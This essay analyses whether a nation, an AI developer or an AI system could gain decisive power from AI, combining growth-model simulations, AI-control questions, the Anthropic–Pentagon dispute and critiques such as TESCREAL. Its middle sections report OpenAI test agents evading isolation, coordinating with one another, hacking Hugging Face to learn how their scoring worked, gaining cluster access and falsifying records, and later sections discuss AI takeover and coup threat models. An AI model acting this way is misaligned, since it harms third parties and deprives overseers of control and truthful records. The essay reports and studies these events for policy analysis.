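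The model compares a leading economy with a following one. It tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, in how widely they use it, and in their hardware, such as chips, data centres and power. Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so zero means equality, about 0.7 means that the leader has twice as much, and about 4.6 means 100 times as much. After an initial head start has ended, the gaps change each year as follows:

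- Change in the quality gap = λₓ × quality gap + β × usage gap
- Change in the usage gap = ρ × quality gap + λ_z × usage gap
- Change in the hardware gap = μ × income gap + λ_h × hardware gap

The three λ terms show how each gap would change if nothing else affected it. They are negative if followers catch up by copying and investing. A λₓ of −0.14 would halve the quality gap in five years. If λₓ is positive, better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster, which is how Sytsma represents recursive self-improvement. β measures how much a country learns from using AI, ρ measures how much AI use rises as AI improves, and μ measures how much extra income goes into hardware. If the leader's advantage in use exceeds its advantage in hardware, a further term holds its use back. The income gap combines the gaps in quality, use and ordinary capital.

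A lead can grow even when λₓ is negative. With plenty of hardware, this happens if

βρ > λₓλ_z

The leader pulls away if learning from use and using what one has learned are together stronger than the forces that help the follower catch up. In one of Sytsma's examples, β and ρ are both 0.9 and both λ terms are −0.2. The product of β and ρ is 0.81 and the product of the λ terms is 0.04, so the leader pulls away without any recursive self-improvement.

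When hardware is short, the leader cannot expand its use of AI just because the AI is better. It has to earn money, buy hardware, learn from the extra use and then earn more. If λₓ is negative, the condition for this loop to widen the gap is

βμ > λₓ(λ_h + μ)

The gap between two countries could narrow while the leader is short of chips and power, then widen once it has enough. In an example that Sytsma calls a stable gap, all three λ terms are −0.15, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and μ is 0.05. When hardware is plentiful, the first condition applies, and the leader pulls away because 0.08 is greater than 0.0225. When hardware is scarce, the second applies, and the follower gradually catches up because 0.01 is less than 0.015.

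### What the simulations can support

Nobody knows the true values of most of these quantities, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader's head start lasted between 3 and 24 months, and each simulation covered 20 years. Early leads faded in about a fifth of the simulations. In about half, the leader became at least 100 times as rich as the follower. A leader 100 times as rich that put 10% of one year's output into AI hardware would spend as much as the follower's entire output over ten years.

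A longer head start made a hundredfold gap more common but did little to change how often leads faded. When investment responded quickly, the share of runs that reached this gap rose from 46% with a three-month head start to 62% with a two-year one. When investment responded slowly, the share rose from 39% to 58%. Even a short head start was often enough to produce the gap when the feedbacks were strong.

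Of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96% had a positive λₓ and took about ten years on average. The rest took longer, and almost all of them depended on the leader reinvesting its income in hardware. Only two relied on learning from use alone, because hardware shortages usually limited growth in use.

These results depend heavily on the range Sytsma chose for λₓ. Every value from −0.30 to 0.50 was equally likely, so about 62% of the runs had self-reinforcing AI progress from the start. About 80% of those runs reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of the others. Someone who thinks recursive self-improvement is unlikely should therefore expect extreme dominance far less often than the overall result suggests.

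The upper limit of 0.50 also rests on a guess about copying. Sytsma started from an estimate that automating research would make software improve about four times as fast. He assumed that half of this improvement matters for the quality of AI in his model, and that a quarter of the extra speed stays with the leader after others have copied what they can. If only a tenth stayed with the leader, the limit would be about 0.2. Davidson and Kokotajlo disagree about how much would stay with the leader. The model also keeps λₓ the same for 20 years, whereas Davidson expects the period of rapid software improvement to end much sooner.

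Sytsma then tested whether a follower could still avoid a hundredfold gap if it waited to act until the leader was five times as rich. "Denial" means policies that slow the leader's research and restrict its hardware, and "containment" means policies that keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets.

| Policy, begun at a fivefold income gap | Hundredfold gap avoided, with self-reinforcing AI progress | Hundredfold gap avoided, without it |
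|---|---|---|
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Medium containment | 1% | 14% |
| Strong containment | 1% | 19% |

Acting earlier helped. Even when progress reinforced itself, strong denial prevented about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps if the follower began soon enough. But the results in the middle column are weak partly because Sytsma assumed the policies had small effects. Even strong denial lowers λₓ by only 0.06, too little to stop progress from reinforcing itself if λₓ starts at 0.3. A treaty that halted automated research altogether would be a different policy. It is also unclear how a follower with a fifth of the leader's income could cut off the leader's supplies, unless it or its allies controlled something the leader could not replace, such as ASML's machines.

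The model cannot show whether an AI system would hold the advantage, because Sytsma rules out a takeover by assuming that AI does what its operators intend and stays under human oversight. Yet in the runs with the fastest self-improvement, where the leading economy becomes richest, its government would have the least time to check its AI systems. The model also treats each economy as a single actor, so if the leader ends up 100 times as rich as its rival, the model does not show whether that wealth belongs to its citizens, its government or one company.

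## Who controls the AI and who controls its developer

Suppose AI made one economy a hundred times as rich as its nearest rival. A government might direct that wealth, or a company might, or the AI systems that the company had come to rely on. Three questions help to tell them apart:

- Who can stop the system?
- Who can redirect it, by giving it new instructions or retraining it?
- Who decides how to use what it produces?

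Different parties may control an AI system and its developer. A power company can stop a data centre by cutting off its electricity, but it cannot direct the models running there. A hospital that rents a model decides how to use its answers, but the developer can retrain the model or withdraw it. To hold a decisive advantage, a party must be able to redirect the system and use its output, without anyone else being able to stop it. A party that can only stop the system may keep others from dominating the world, but that power does not let it dominate the world itself.

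Events in 2026 tested developers' control over their AI and the US government's control over developers. OpenAI briefly lost control of some of its own agents, and Anthropic refused terms that the US government wanted.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well agents built on several of its models could hack. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards for the test and had tried to cut the agents off from the internet and from one another. The agents got past both barriers and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts other people's AI models and data.

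Three investigators from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a shared place to leave messages and posted more than 70,000 messages and files there within five days. About 700 of them joined the attack and divided up the work. One agent handed out about a tenth of the assignments while it was active.

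Many of the agents had tasks they could not solve. Before the attack, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents soon found a way to cheat, but they believed the scoring program would check how they had got their answers. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. The program did not check their methods, so the attack gained them nothing.

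OpenAI could have stopped the agents for weeks before the attack, but it did not realise that it needed to. In late May, one team saw agents leaving messages and using the internet without permission. When a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, the staff on call traced the activity to the hacking test and advised that there was no need to stop it, according to OpenAI's technical report. The company took the affected system offline on 5 July but resumed testing two days later, when the managers in charge still did not know that agents were working together.

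The power to switch a system off is much less useful if the system can hide the reasons for doing so. The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July and said it had told law enforcement but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and linked it to the attack the next day. By then the agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Some had tried to falsify the records of what they had done, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the records it examined.

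During the attack, the agents also redirected one another. One hesitated because nobody had asked it to harm a real company, then carried on after another agent posted a message giving permission. Others refused to take part. OpenAI was not using all the means it had to redirect the agents. It later found that the instructions and software it gives ordinary ChatGPT users could make this kind of attack more than 100 times less likely in the same test. It also estimated that monitoring it already used elsewhere would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

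This is strong evidence that a leading developer can lose control of what its AI does, but much weaker evidence about the AI's goals. METR did not investigate whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances or whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. It also had to rely on AI to read most of the records and expects that some errors remain. One of the investigators, writing personally in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack a major warning shot and perhaps the last one. Both that interpretation and Christiano's comparison with a takeover attempt depend on what stronger systems would do.

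The agents did not gain any lasting power either. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model that had led the attack, so that even its own researchers could not use it.

### Whether developers can still stop

OpenAI then paused certain training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It also delayed the release of GPT-6 Astra, which had not been involved in the attack, and limited access to the model's hacking abilities. In September it paused training again after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

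So OpenAI could still stop its systems and was willing to accept a costly delay. But none of the models is known to have resisted a pause, so the pauses show little about what would happen if one did. The second pause was necessary because the repairs during the first had not been enough. In October, METR and Redwood reported further weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions unmonitored. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its products' safeguards, but the two groups had not checked the repairs.

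There is some evidence that retraining changed how the models behave. OpenAI built a test based on the July attack, in which a model could try to break into nearby systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs without the usual safeguards, and Astra never did. However, OpenAI designed the test itself, and a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested.

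OpenAI now tells staff to pause an activity after the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It eventually wants shutdowns for severe problems to be fully automatic. This would help with agents that act faster than people can review their work, but the company would then depend on the monitoring system to detect when other systems should be stopped.

A developer may also be able to stop but decide that it would lose too much by doing so. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models became too powerful for it to control, but withdrew the promise in February, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Just before OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic insisted that its own safety measures were good enough for it to continue, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)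 reported. Each company decided for itself whether to pause. A White House official said OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration that it would delay Astra, which suggests that the government was relying on the company to tell it.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The US government has been much more forceful about how it may use AI than about when companies should stop developing it. In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, which later sought the right to use Anthropic's model Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

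Negotiations broke down in early 2026. President Trump ordered federal agencies to cut ties with the company, and on 27 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that he was designating it a "supply chain risk". The Pentagon can use this label to bar a company's products from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it. Hegseth issued the formal decision four days later. Seventeen former national security officials have since told an appeals court that he reached his conclusion before finding reasons for it, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

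The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, with opposite results. In August a federal court in California struck down the designation made under a law on the risk that an adversary might sabotage military systems. The court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about its concerns.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law behind it covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person". According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority held that a company can be a risk without intending harm. It found that the Pentagon had penalised Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its public statements. It also excused the Pentagon's failure to follow the procedure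 the law requires before such a decision. The dissenting judge thought the law did require malicious intent, according to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless the court rehears the case and rules for Anthropic, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its contracts.

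The government could stop the Pentagon and its contractors from using Claude for military work, but it did not stop Anthropic from developing Claude and could not make the company remove the two limits. Anthropic could refuse to let the Pentagon use Claude in certain ways, but it could not make the Pentagon buy Claude on Anthropic's terms.

The case also showed that a developer can affect how customers use a model after handing it over. The government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the version made for official use after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). But the court accepted that Anthropic's training could itself restrict military operations, and cited cases in which Claude had refused government tasks. Anthropic later resolved those problems. A built-in refusal doesn't give the developer control over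 the model, because the developer can't use it to issue new orders, but military planners still have to account for it.

### The other powers of a state

Supply-chain laws mostly let a government refuse a company's products, but other laws give it stronger powers. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets a US president require companies to accept and prioritize orders needed for national defence. It is less clear whether the Act would cover an order to retrain a model that refuses certain requests, because the company would have to make a different product, not just deliver an existing one sooner. Governments can also use export controls to keep chips and models from foreign customers, and competition law to break up a company.

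The government can also take over a company, although it normally needs Congress's approval and must pay compensation. President Wilson took control of the railways in December 1917 under a law Congress passed in 1916, and the government ran them until 1920. President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him six to three because Congress had not authorised the seizure.

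If the government took over an AI developer, it could stop the company's systems immediately. Redirecting them would be harder, because the government would need the people who know how to train them, and those people could leave, as OpenAI's staff threatened to do in 2023. If AI systems did most of the research, the government would depend less on staff, because it would acquire those systems along with the data centres. But it would have to be sure that the systems had no hidden loyalty to their previous owner.

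For now, the Trump administration prefers voluntary agreements. In September 2026 it reached a legally unenforceable accord with leading AI companies that relies on internal controls and outside auditors, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Officials met the companies on 3 December and agreed on dates, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists. Each company is to hire an external auditor and set up an internal team to monitor its models' safety by the end of the year. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum standards for its internal controls, and aims to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

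The auditors might notice early signs of trouble like those OpenAI missed. But the companies will hire them, and none of the commitments the White House listed lets an official stop a training run. Anthropic attended the meeting even though the Pentagon was still treating it as a security risk. The government was asking the company to monitor its models more closely while punishing it for restricting how the military could use them.

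### China

A developer in China has much less freedom to refuse state demands. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to assist state intelligence work. Many large private companies have Communist Party committees, and state bodies have bought small stakes with special rights in some technology companies. In 2021, for example, a state body bought 1% of an important ByteDance subsidiary and appointed a director.

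In October 2020 the businessman Jack Ma publicly criticised China's financial regulators. Days later the authorities halted the share sale of his company, Ant Group, which would have raised more than $34 billion. He gave up control of Ant in 2023. A Chinese company could hardly expect a judge to overrule the Communist Party, whereas Anthropic challenged the US government in two courts and won in one.

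China's government is better placed to stop a developer and to decide who gets its products. It may not be better at learning what the developer's models can do, since what happened to Ant gives companies a reason to conceal bad news. The Party's authority over a company also cannot make up for the company's poor control of its AI.

### Hosts, investors and published models

Other countries and private users can have some of the powers that the three tests look for. Their powers depend on whether they have the machines, the money or a copy of the model:

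| | Can they stop it? | Can they redirect it? | Can they decide how to use its output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country that hosts a data centre | Yes, on its own territory | Not without access to the model and people who can retrain it | Only if it buys the service or takes over the machines |
| Foreign investor | Rarely, though it can refuse to provide more money | Only if it has enough votes to change the management | Usually not |
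| User of an open-weight model | Only their own copy | Their own copy, given enough chips and skill | Yes |

One country may combine several of these roles. In May 2025 OpenAI announced plans for a large data centre in Abu Dhabi with the Emirati company G42, and the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX already owned a stake in OpenAI. The Emirates could threaten to cut off the data centre's electricity and withhold future investment. That might get them a better deal, but it would not let them direct OpenAI's research. If they seized the machines and copied the model, they could use it without OpenAI's permission, but would still need American chips to run many more copies.

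Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release. OpenAI repeatedly delayed one in 2025 to run more safety tests for this reason, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch*. Even the Chinese Communist Party cannot stop every copy of a Chinese company's model once people abroad have downloaded it. A published model is therefore unlikely to give its developer a decisive advantage, unless the developer keeps a much better one for itself. If the published model had dangerous goals of its own, nobody could switch off all the copies.

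### Whether a state would act in time

Some people think a state would take over any developer that came close to decisive power. Christiano made a similar prediction, that a dominant firm would probably have its assets taken by force. The Pentagon dispute supports this view. The government acted against a leading American developer over two contract terms, and an appeals court deferred to it on national security. The government would probably react much more strongly if it believed a company was building an army.

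But in that dispute, Anthropic had told the Pentagon exactly what it would not allow. Neither a chief executive planning a coup nor an AI system preparing to escape would announce the plan. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in to link it to its own agents, and outside officials would often depend on the developer to tell them about such incidents. The American government would have the most difficulty with a company that did not know what its systems were doing, because the company could answer every question honestly and still misinform the government.

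Excluding a developer from contracts also becomes a less useful punishment as the developer approaches decisive power. The Pentagon could exclude Anthropic because OpenAI, Google and xAI had won similar contracts. Even so, the former officials pointed out that the Pentagon was still interested in Claude Mythos for its hacking abilities. If one developer were far ahead of the rest, refusing its products would hurt the armed forces more than the company, and the government might have to choose between accepting the company's terms and seizing the company.

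By then, seizing the developer might be dangerous. If the army, tax office and police all used its models, the developer could threaten to withdraw them. A government can reduce this risk by buying from several suppliers, running the models on its own computers, and keeping staff who can work without them. It would need to take these precautions while they still seemed unnecessary and expensive.

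The state probably has enough time to deal with a company that hopes to dominate through wealth, because factories are visible and take years to build. It may have very little time if the danger comes from hacking or from hidden loyalties in military software.

Even if the state acted in time, it would not be clear who held the advantage. In the Anthropic dispute, the president and defence secretary were on one side and a federal judge in California was on the other. If a president took over a developer, the nation might hold the advantage as long as he obeyed the courts and Congress, but if he ignored them, he and a few officials would hold it, much as if they had staged an AI-enabled coup.

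## Whether the three cases are one claim

One holder can absorb another, for example if a president seizes an AI developer and keeps its power for himself. Some critics doubt that the three arguments were ever separate. They think people who fear superintelligence and people who race to build it share nearly all their beliefs and disagree mainly about the outcome.

### The critics' case

In 2023 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven beliefs that they say drive the race to build AI at or above the human level. DAIR's *TESCREAL*, a page from the research institute that Gebru founded, lists the seven:

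- Transhumanism holds that people should use technology to improve their bodies and minds.
- Extropianism is an early form of transhumanism that looks forward to endless improvement.
- Singularitarianism holds that machines smarter than humans will soon transform the world.
- Cosmism looks forward to spreading intelligence through space.
- Rationalism here means the ideas of an online community, formed around Eliezer Yudkowsky, that tries to reason better.
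- Effective altruism tries to work out by calculation how to do the most good.
- Longtermism holds that the effects of our actions on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

In the paper that DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* introduces, Gebru and Torres trace the values behind the race to the Anglo-American eugenics movement, which wanted to breed better humans and ranked people by intelligence. Torres thinks the goal is now immortality and trillions of people living among the stars, and in a passage quoted by Mindplex calls superintelligent AI "the most straightforward way" to get there. The theory doesn't require everyone in the field to share these beliefs, and a guide to the paper from Globaia notes that many people who work on AI are unaware of any connection with them.

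On this account, the people who expect AI to kill us and the "accelerationists" who want it as soon as possible have closely related ideologies. In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race* (2026), Torres says their quarrel is "among family members who share most everything else". Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* describes an imaginary map of ideologies five feet wide, on which effective altruism and accelerationism are an inch apart. The field of AI ethics, which studies harms such as biased algorithms and the exploitation of workers, is three feet away. Effective altruists and accelerationists differ mainly in how likely they think AI is to cause an existential catastrophe.

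The science writer Adam Becker makes a similar case in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He treats Yudkowsky's fear of a hostile superintelligence and the inventor Ray Kurzweil's hope for a benevolent one as versions of the same faith in technology. He also objects that intelligence is not a single quantity that a machine could have more of. An article from the Social Science Research Council describes the usual story, in which AI is now about as smart as someone with a PhD, will soon be smarter than the smartest human, and then becomes a "quasi-magical entity". This is close to Patel's complaint that people confuse intelligence with power, since a PhD gives a person very little power.

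In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, focuses more on who benefits from claims about superintelligence. He points out that the people who warn most loudly about it are often building it. By warning of extinction, a chief executive can present himself as humanity's reluctant guardian, who needs a lot of money and very little regulation. O'Sullivan calls the prophecy "less a warning about machines than a strategy for power". If he is right, the claim that AI might take power helps its developers gain power. He thinks the claim that a nation could gain permanent dominance helps them too, because the idea of a race with China makes restraint look unpatriotic.

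### What the criticism establishes

Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether the label is informative. The doubt is reasonable, because the label covers people who want opposite things. Yudkowsky has called for the world to shut AI development down, while the investor Marc Andreessen, whom Gebru and Torres also count as a TESCREAList, has argued that AI will save the world. The two may hold very similar beliefs about the distant future, but on policy Yudkowsky is closer to the AI ethicists, who also want governments to restrain AI companies.

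A shared origin does not make a belief false, but it does affect how much weight agreement deserves. O'Sullivan notes that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* became required reading in Silicon Valley. If a researcher who fears AI and an executive who sells it both took from that book the idea that superintelligence would bring decisive power, they haven't confirmed it independently, and their agreement should persuade an outsider less than agreement between opponents usually would.

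O'Sullivan's argument about motives fits some people better than others. A chief executive may gain investors by describing his product as nearly all-powerful, but the companies would gain nothing if governments took Yudkowsky's advice. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were also expensive, although O'Sullivan thinks the company cares only about profit. His argument is more useful as a reason to distrust figures that only a company can check, such as Anthropic's ratings of how much research Claude leads.

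In December 2025, he also wrote that the early theory of superintelligence was brilliant but had nothing to do with how AI actually developed. Seven months later, the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face behaved much as the theory's followers had expected. The agents gained no lasting power, so the attack does not confirm the theory's conclusion. It is also not evidence against O'Sullivan's complaint that governments neglect the people AI already harms, such as warehouse workers whose every movement is controlled by a program.

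### When writers change the holder

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts experts' statements into three groups, which shows what the two camps share. According to the "dominance doctrine", the first actor to build superintelligence will gain overwhelming power over everyone else. According to the "extinction doctrine", people will lose control of superintelligence and die or permanently lose power. According to the "replacement doctrine", AI will take over much human work without overturning the political and economic order.

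Followers of the first two doctrines largely agree about how fast AI will improve and how powerful it will become, so the critics are right that the two camps share an important premise. But the camps disagree about whether AI's operators can control it, which determines who would end up with the power.

"The first actor" could be a company or a country, so the dominance doctrine combines two of the three possible holders, the developer and the nation. Some of the statements that Amadori and colleagues collected do the same. Anthropic once told investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that companies in the United States and other democracies must have better models than China's "if we want to prevail". The first statement describes a lead held by companies, and the second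 counts such a lead as a victory for the democracies. That follows only if the democracies can direct the companies, but Anthropic has since gone to court against its own government.

Other writers openly name more than one possible holder. Aschenbrenner writes that "whoever controls superintelligence" may be able to seize power from everyone else, but he also warns that the AI systems may "conspire to cut out the humans" unless researchers solve the problem of control. The statements are consistent because the second is conditional. Hendrycks and his co-authors compare a nation that alone possesses superintelligence to the conquistadors, but they also call loss of control "highly likely and the default" if people let AI improve itself at full speed. So a nation that took the fastest route to superintelligence would probably not get to use it, which is one reason they oppose a race.

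Probabilities can hide the same change. Amodei has put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation at 10% to 25%, which covers the model itself going wrong, people or states misusing it, and AI leading to a conflict. The total alone doesn't show whether he is more worried about the AI, its owners or a war between countries, though each would call for different precautions.

### The Manhattan trap

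The best argument for a connection starts from what supporters of a race already believe. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, assume for the sake of argument that the first state with superintelligence could defeat even nuclear powers, and that states want above all to survive and know what is at stake. They find that the state would still have to get past three barriers, one after another.

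The first is war, because a rival that cannot keep up by stealing the technology has a reason to attack before the project is finished. A country could avoid this threat only if its rival did not understand superintelligence, did not know about the project, or was confident of winning. But a rival that did not understand superintelligence would not be racing, and one confident of winning would have to be very close behind, which would leave no time for safety.

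The second barrier is that the state could lose control of its own AI. An AI that could overwhelm every army could also overwhelm the state that built it, so losing control would be as bad as defeat by a foreign power. Katzke and Futerman argue that losing control would also be more likely than with a weaker system. To be decisive, the AI would have to beat its rivals' newest AI as well as today's armies. Slower progress would give rivals time to copy the AI or intervene, so it would probably have to improve very rapidly, which would make it harder to control.

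If the state gets past that barrier, the few people who run the project might stage a coup, since they would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as the state has over foreigners. A race makes a coup harder to prevent because the project would be secret and hurried. An American victory could therefore end American democracy, which the race was meant to protect.

The second and third steps have a weak point. The argument begins with an AI that gives a state a decisive advantage and moves to one that "would wield a decisive advantage" itself. If an American AI could find every Chinese missile submarine, the United States might be able to disarm China, but only because it also had the ships and missiles to destroy them. An escaped AI would have no ships or missiles, and knowing where the submarines were would not help a plotter surround the White House.

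Katzke and Futerman reply in effect that a decisive system would have to act on its own, because much of its military value would come from doing so. An AI that commanded an army of robots would threaten its own government if it escaped control or obeyed the wrong person. The connection is therefore strong if the advantage comes from autonomous forces and much weaker if it comes from information that people use.

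The two authors use the three barriers to argue that neither the United States nor China should want to race. In their example, each country scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. A country that trusts its rival to hold back should hold back too, since it would score 10 instead of 2. They call this a trust dilemma, unlike a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by betraying the other whatever the other does.

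With these scores, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will. This threshold assumes that a lone winner scores only 2. If the winner scored 9, the threshold would rise to one half. The score for winning is low only if the AI might take over or a few people might seize the state, so a government's reasons for racing depend on how seriously it takes the other two cases.

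A government that takes both seriously might still race. In another example from the same paper, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. A state that regards Chinese domination as no better than extinction will accept the 10% risk. An agreement that China could not secretly break would lower the 20% chance, so the paper calls for ways to verify one.

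### A coup and a takeover

Tom Davidson, a co-author of Forethought's report on coups, connects the cases of the AI and its developer more directly. His basic argument for an AI takeover has three steps: people build superhuman AI, it wants power for goals they did not intend, and it seizes power for itself. For a coup, he changes the second step so that a small group controls the AI, which then seizes power for the group.

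Many of the same defences would help against both a takeover by misaligned AI and a coup by people using AI. An audit for hidden goals might find a secret loyalty to the chief executive or an aim that nobody intended. Strict security would make it harder for an AI to copy itself out of the company and for an insider to tamper with its training. Davidson also suggests that the risk of a coup might persuade the world to slow AI development if the evidence for misaligned AI is too weak to do so.

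The second steps still contradict each other, since the AI cannot both obey the plotter and pursue its own goals against him. But a plotter might find out too late which it was doing. As people discussing the parallel online pointed out, he could hardly ask other humans to check his AI during a coup, because most of them would oppose him. His attempt would therefore give a misaligned system an unusually good opportunity to take power. The system might even leave him in office for a while if foreign governments preferred to deal with a person. If it handed over power it could have kept, that would be good evidence that he controlled it.

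The two dangers can also call for different policies. Some people in the same discussion supposed that rule by a human dictator would be only a tenth as bad as rule by a misaligned AI. On that assumption, preventing a coup that would have ended a reckless race might make the worse outcome more likely. Davidson replied that most measures against coups should reduce both risks, but he agreed that people should check each measure for this effect. He has also argued that a human takeover might be worse than an AI takeover, in which case the objection fails.

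### Why one case can succeed without the others

Mateusz gives the clearest reason to treat the cases separately. He doubts that the United States can soon build an AI that would let it dominate China, but he says this is no reason to doubt that AI could soon cause a catastrophe. An AI might be able to overthrow or badly damage human civilisation without being able to reliably shift the balance between countries in one side's favour, especially by means that side would find morally acceptable.

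A national victory has to meet conditions that an AI takeover does not. The United States would want its own cities to survive and, if it meant to spread democracy, most people in China too. It would also have to trust the plan enough to risk a nuclear war. A misaligned AI might care about none of this. If it could release a disease that killed most people everywhere, it might do so, but no government could win a war that way, because its own citizens would die too.

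Nuclear deterrence also works differently against an AI. China can threaten American cities, but an escaped AI has no cities and may be running on computers in both countries. It does need electricity and chips, so a threat to destroy data centres might restrain it. But governments would have to know which ones to hit and be willing to destroy their own.

Mateusz's remark about civilisation shows that AI could be extremely dangerous even if it could never make one country supreme. It does not show that AI could gain lasting control, because a system could be able to destroy a civilisation without being able to dominate it. An AI that killed the people it still relied on for electricity, for example, would not hold a decisive advantage for long.

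A country might also win with AI that could never take over by itself. The system that finds submarines would be an example if it did nothing else. Mateusz notes that such a system might depend on what a superpower already has, so an AI that made the United States or China dominant might not do the same for Somalia. The advantage would then come partly from the AI's intelligence and partly from what the country already had.

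### Which premises the cases share

The cases differ most clearly in what each requires of the others' premises:

| Premise | For the AI system to hold the advantage | For the developer | For the nation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is capable enough to overcome the holder's rivals | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| People can control the AI | Must be false | Needed | Needed |
| The state can direct the developer | Does not matter if neither can control the AI | Must be false, or the state must act too late | Needed |
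| One project keeps the best AI to itself | Helps, but rival systems might join the takeover | Needed | Needed, against other countries |
| Nuclear retaliation no longer deters the holder | Probably true already, unless people threaten its computers | Needed to rule beyond its own country | Needed |
| The holder can get weapons and factories | Must steal them or find people or robots to supply them | Must build them without the state stopping it | Mostly has them |

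The first premise is the only one that all three cases need, and it covers much of what the critics mean by a shared belief in intelligence as power. Even this premise varies between the cases, because "rivals" means everyone for the AI, the home state for the developer, and other countries for the nation.

The cases compete on the second and third premises. Evidence that a developer cannot control its AI supports the system's case and weakens the other two. Evidence that a state can seize and use a developer's systems supports the nation's case and weakens the developer's. A person can reasonably give some probability to each of the three outcomes, but cannot expect all three to happen at once.

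### An example with invented numbers

A calculation shows how this works. All the numbers below are invented and are not estimates. Suppose there is a 0.5 chance that AI becomes capable enough for any of the three to dominate the world, and that each later number assumes the earlier steps have happened:

- **AI system:** control fails (0.3) and the AI prevails over everyone who resists (0.5). The result is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.075.
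- **Developer:** control holds (0.7), the developer has an exclusive lead (0.2), and the state does not intervene (0.2). The result is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.014.
- **Nation:** control holds (0.7), the state commands the developer (0.8), it has a large enough lead over other countries (0.3), and it overcomes nuclear deterrence (0.2). The result is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.2, or about 0.017.

Changes to these numbers can affect the three results very differently:

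| Change | AI system | Developer | Nation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.075 | 0.014 | 0.017 |
| Chance of sufficient capability falls from 0.5 to 0.25 | 0.038 | 0.007 | 0.008 |
| Chance that control fails rises from 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.150 | 0.008 | 0.010 |
| Control fails at 0.6, and both chances of a lead double | 0.150 | 0.016 | 0.019 |
| The AI's chance of prevailing falls from 0.5 to 0.1 | 0.015 | 0.014 | 0.017 |

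Halving the chance of sufficient capability halves all three results, so news that AI has become better at mathematics or hacking may make all three cases look stronger without helping to choose between them. Doubling the chance that control fails doubles the AI's result and reduces the other two by more than 40%.

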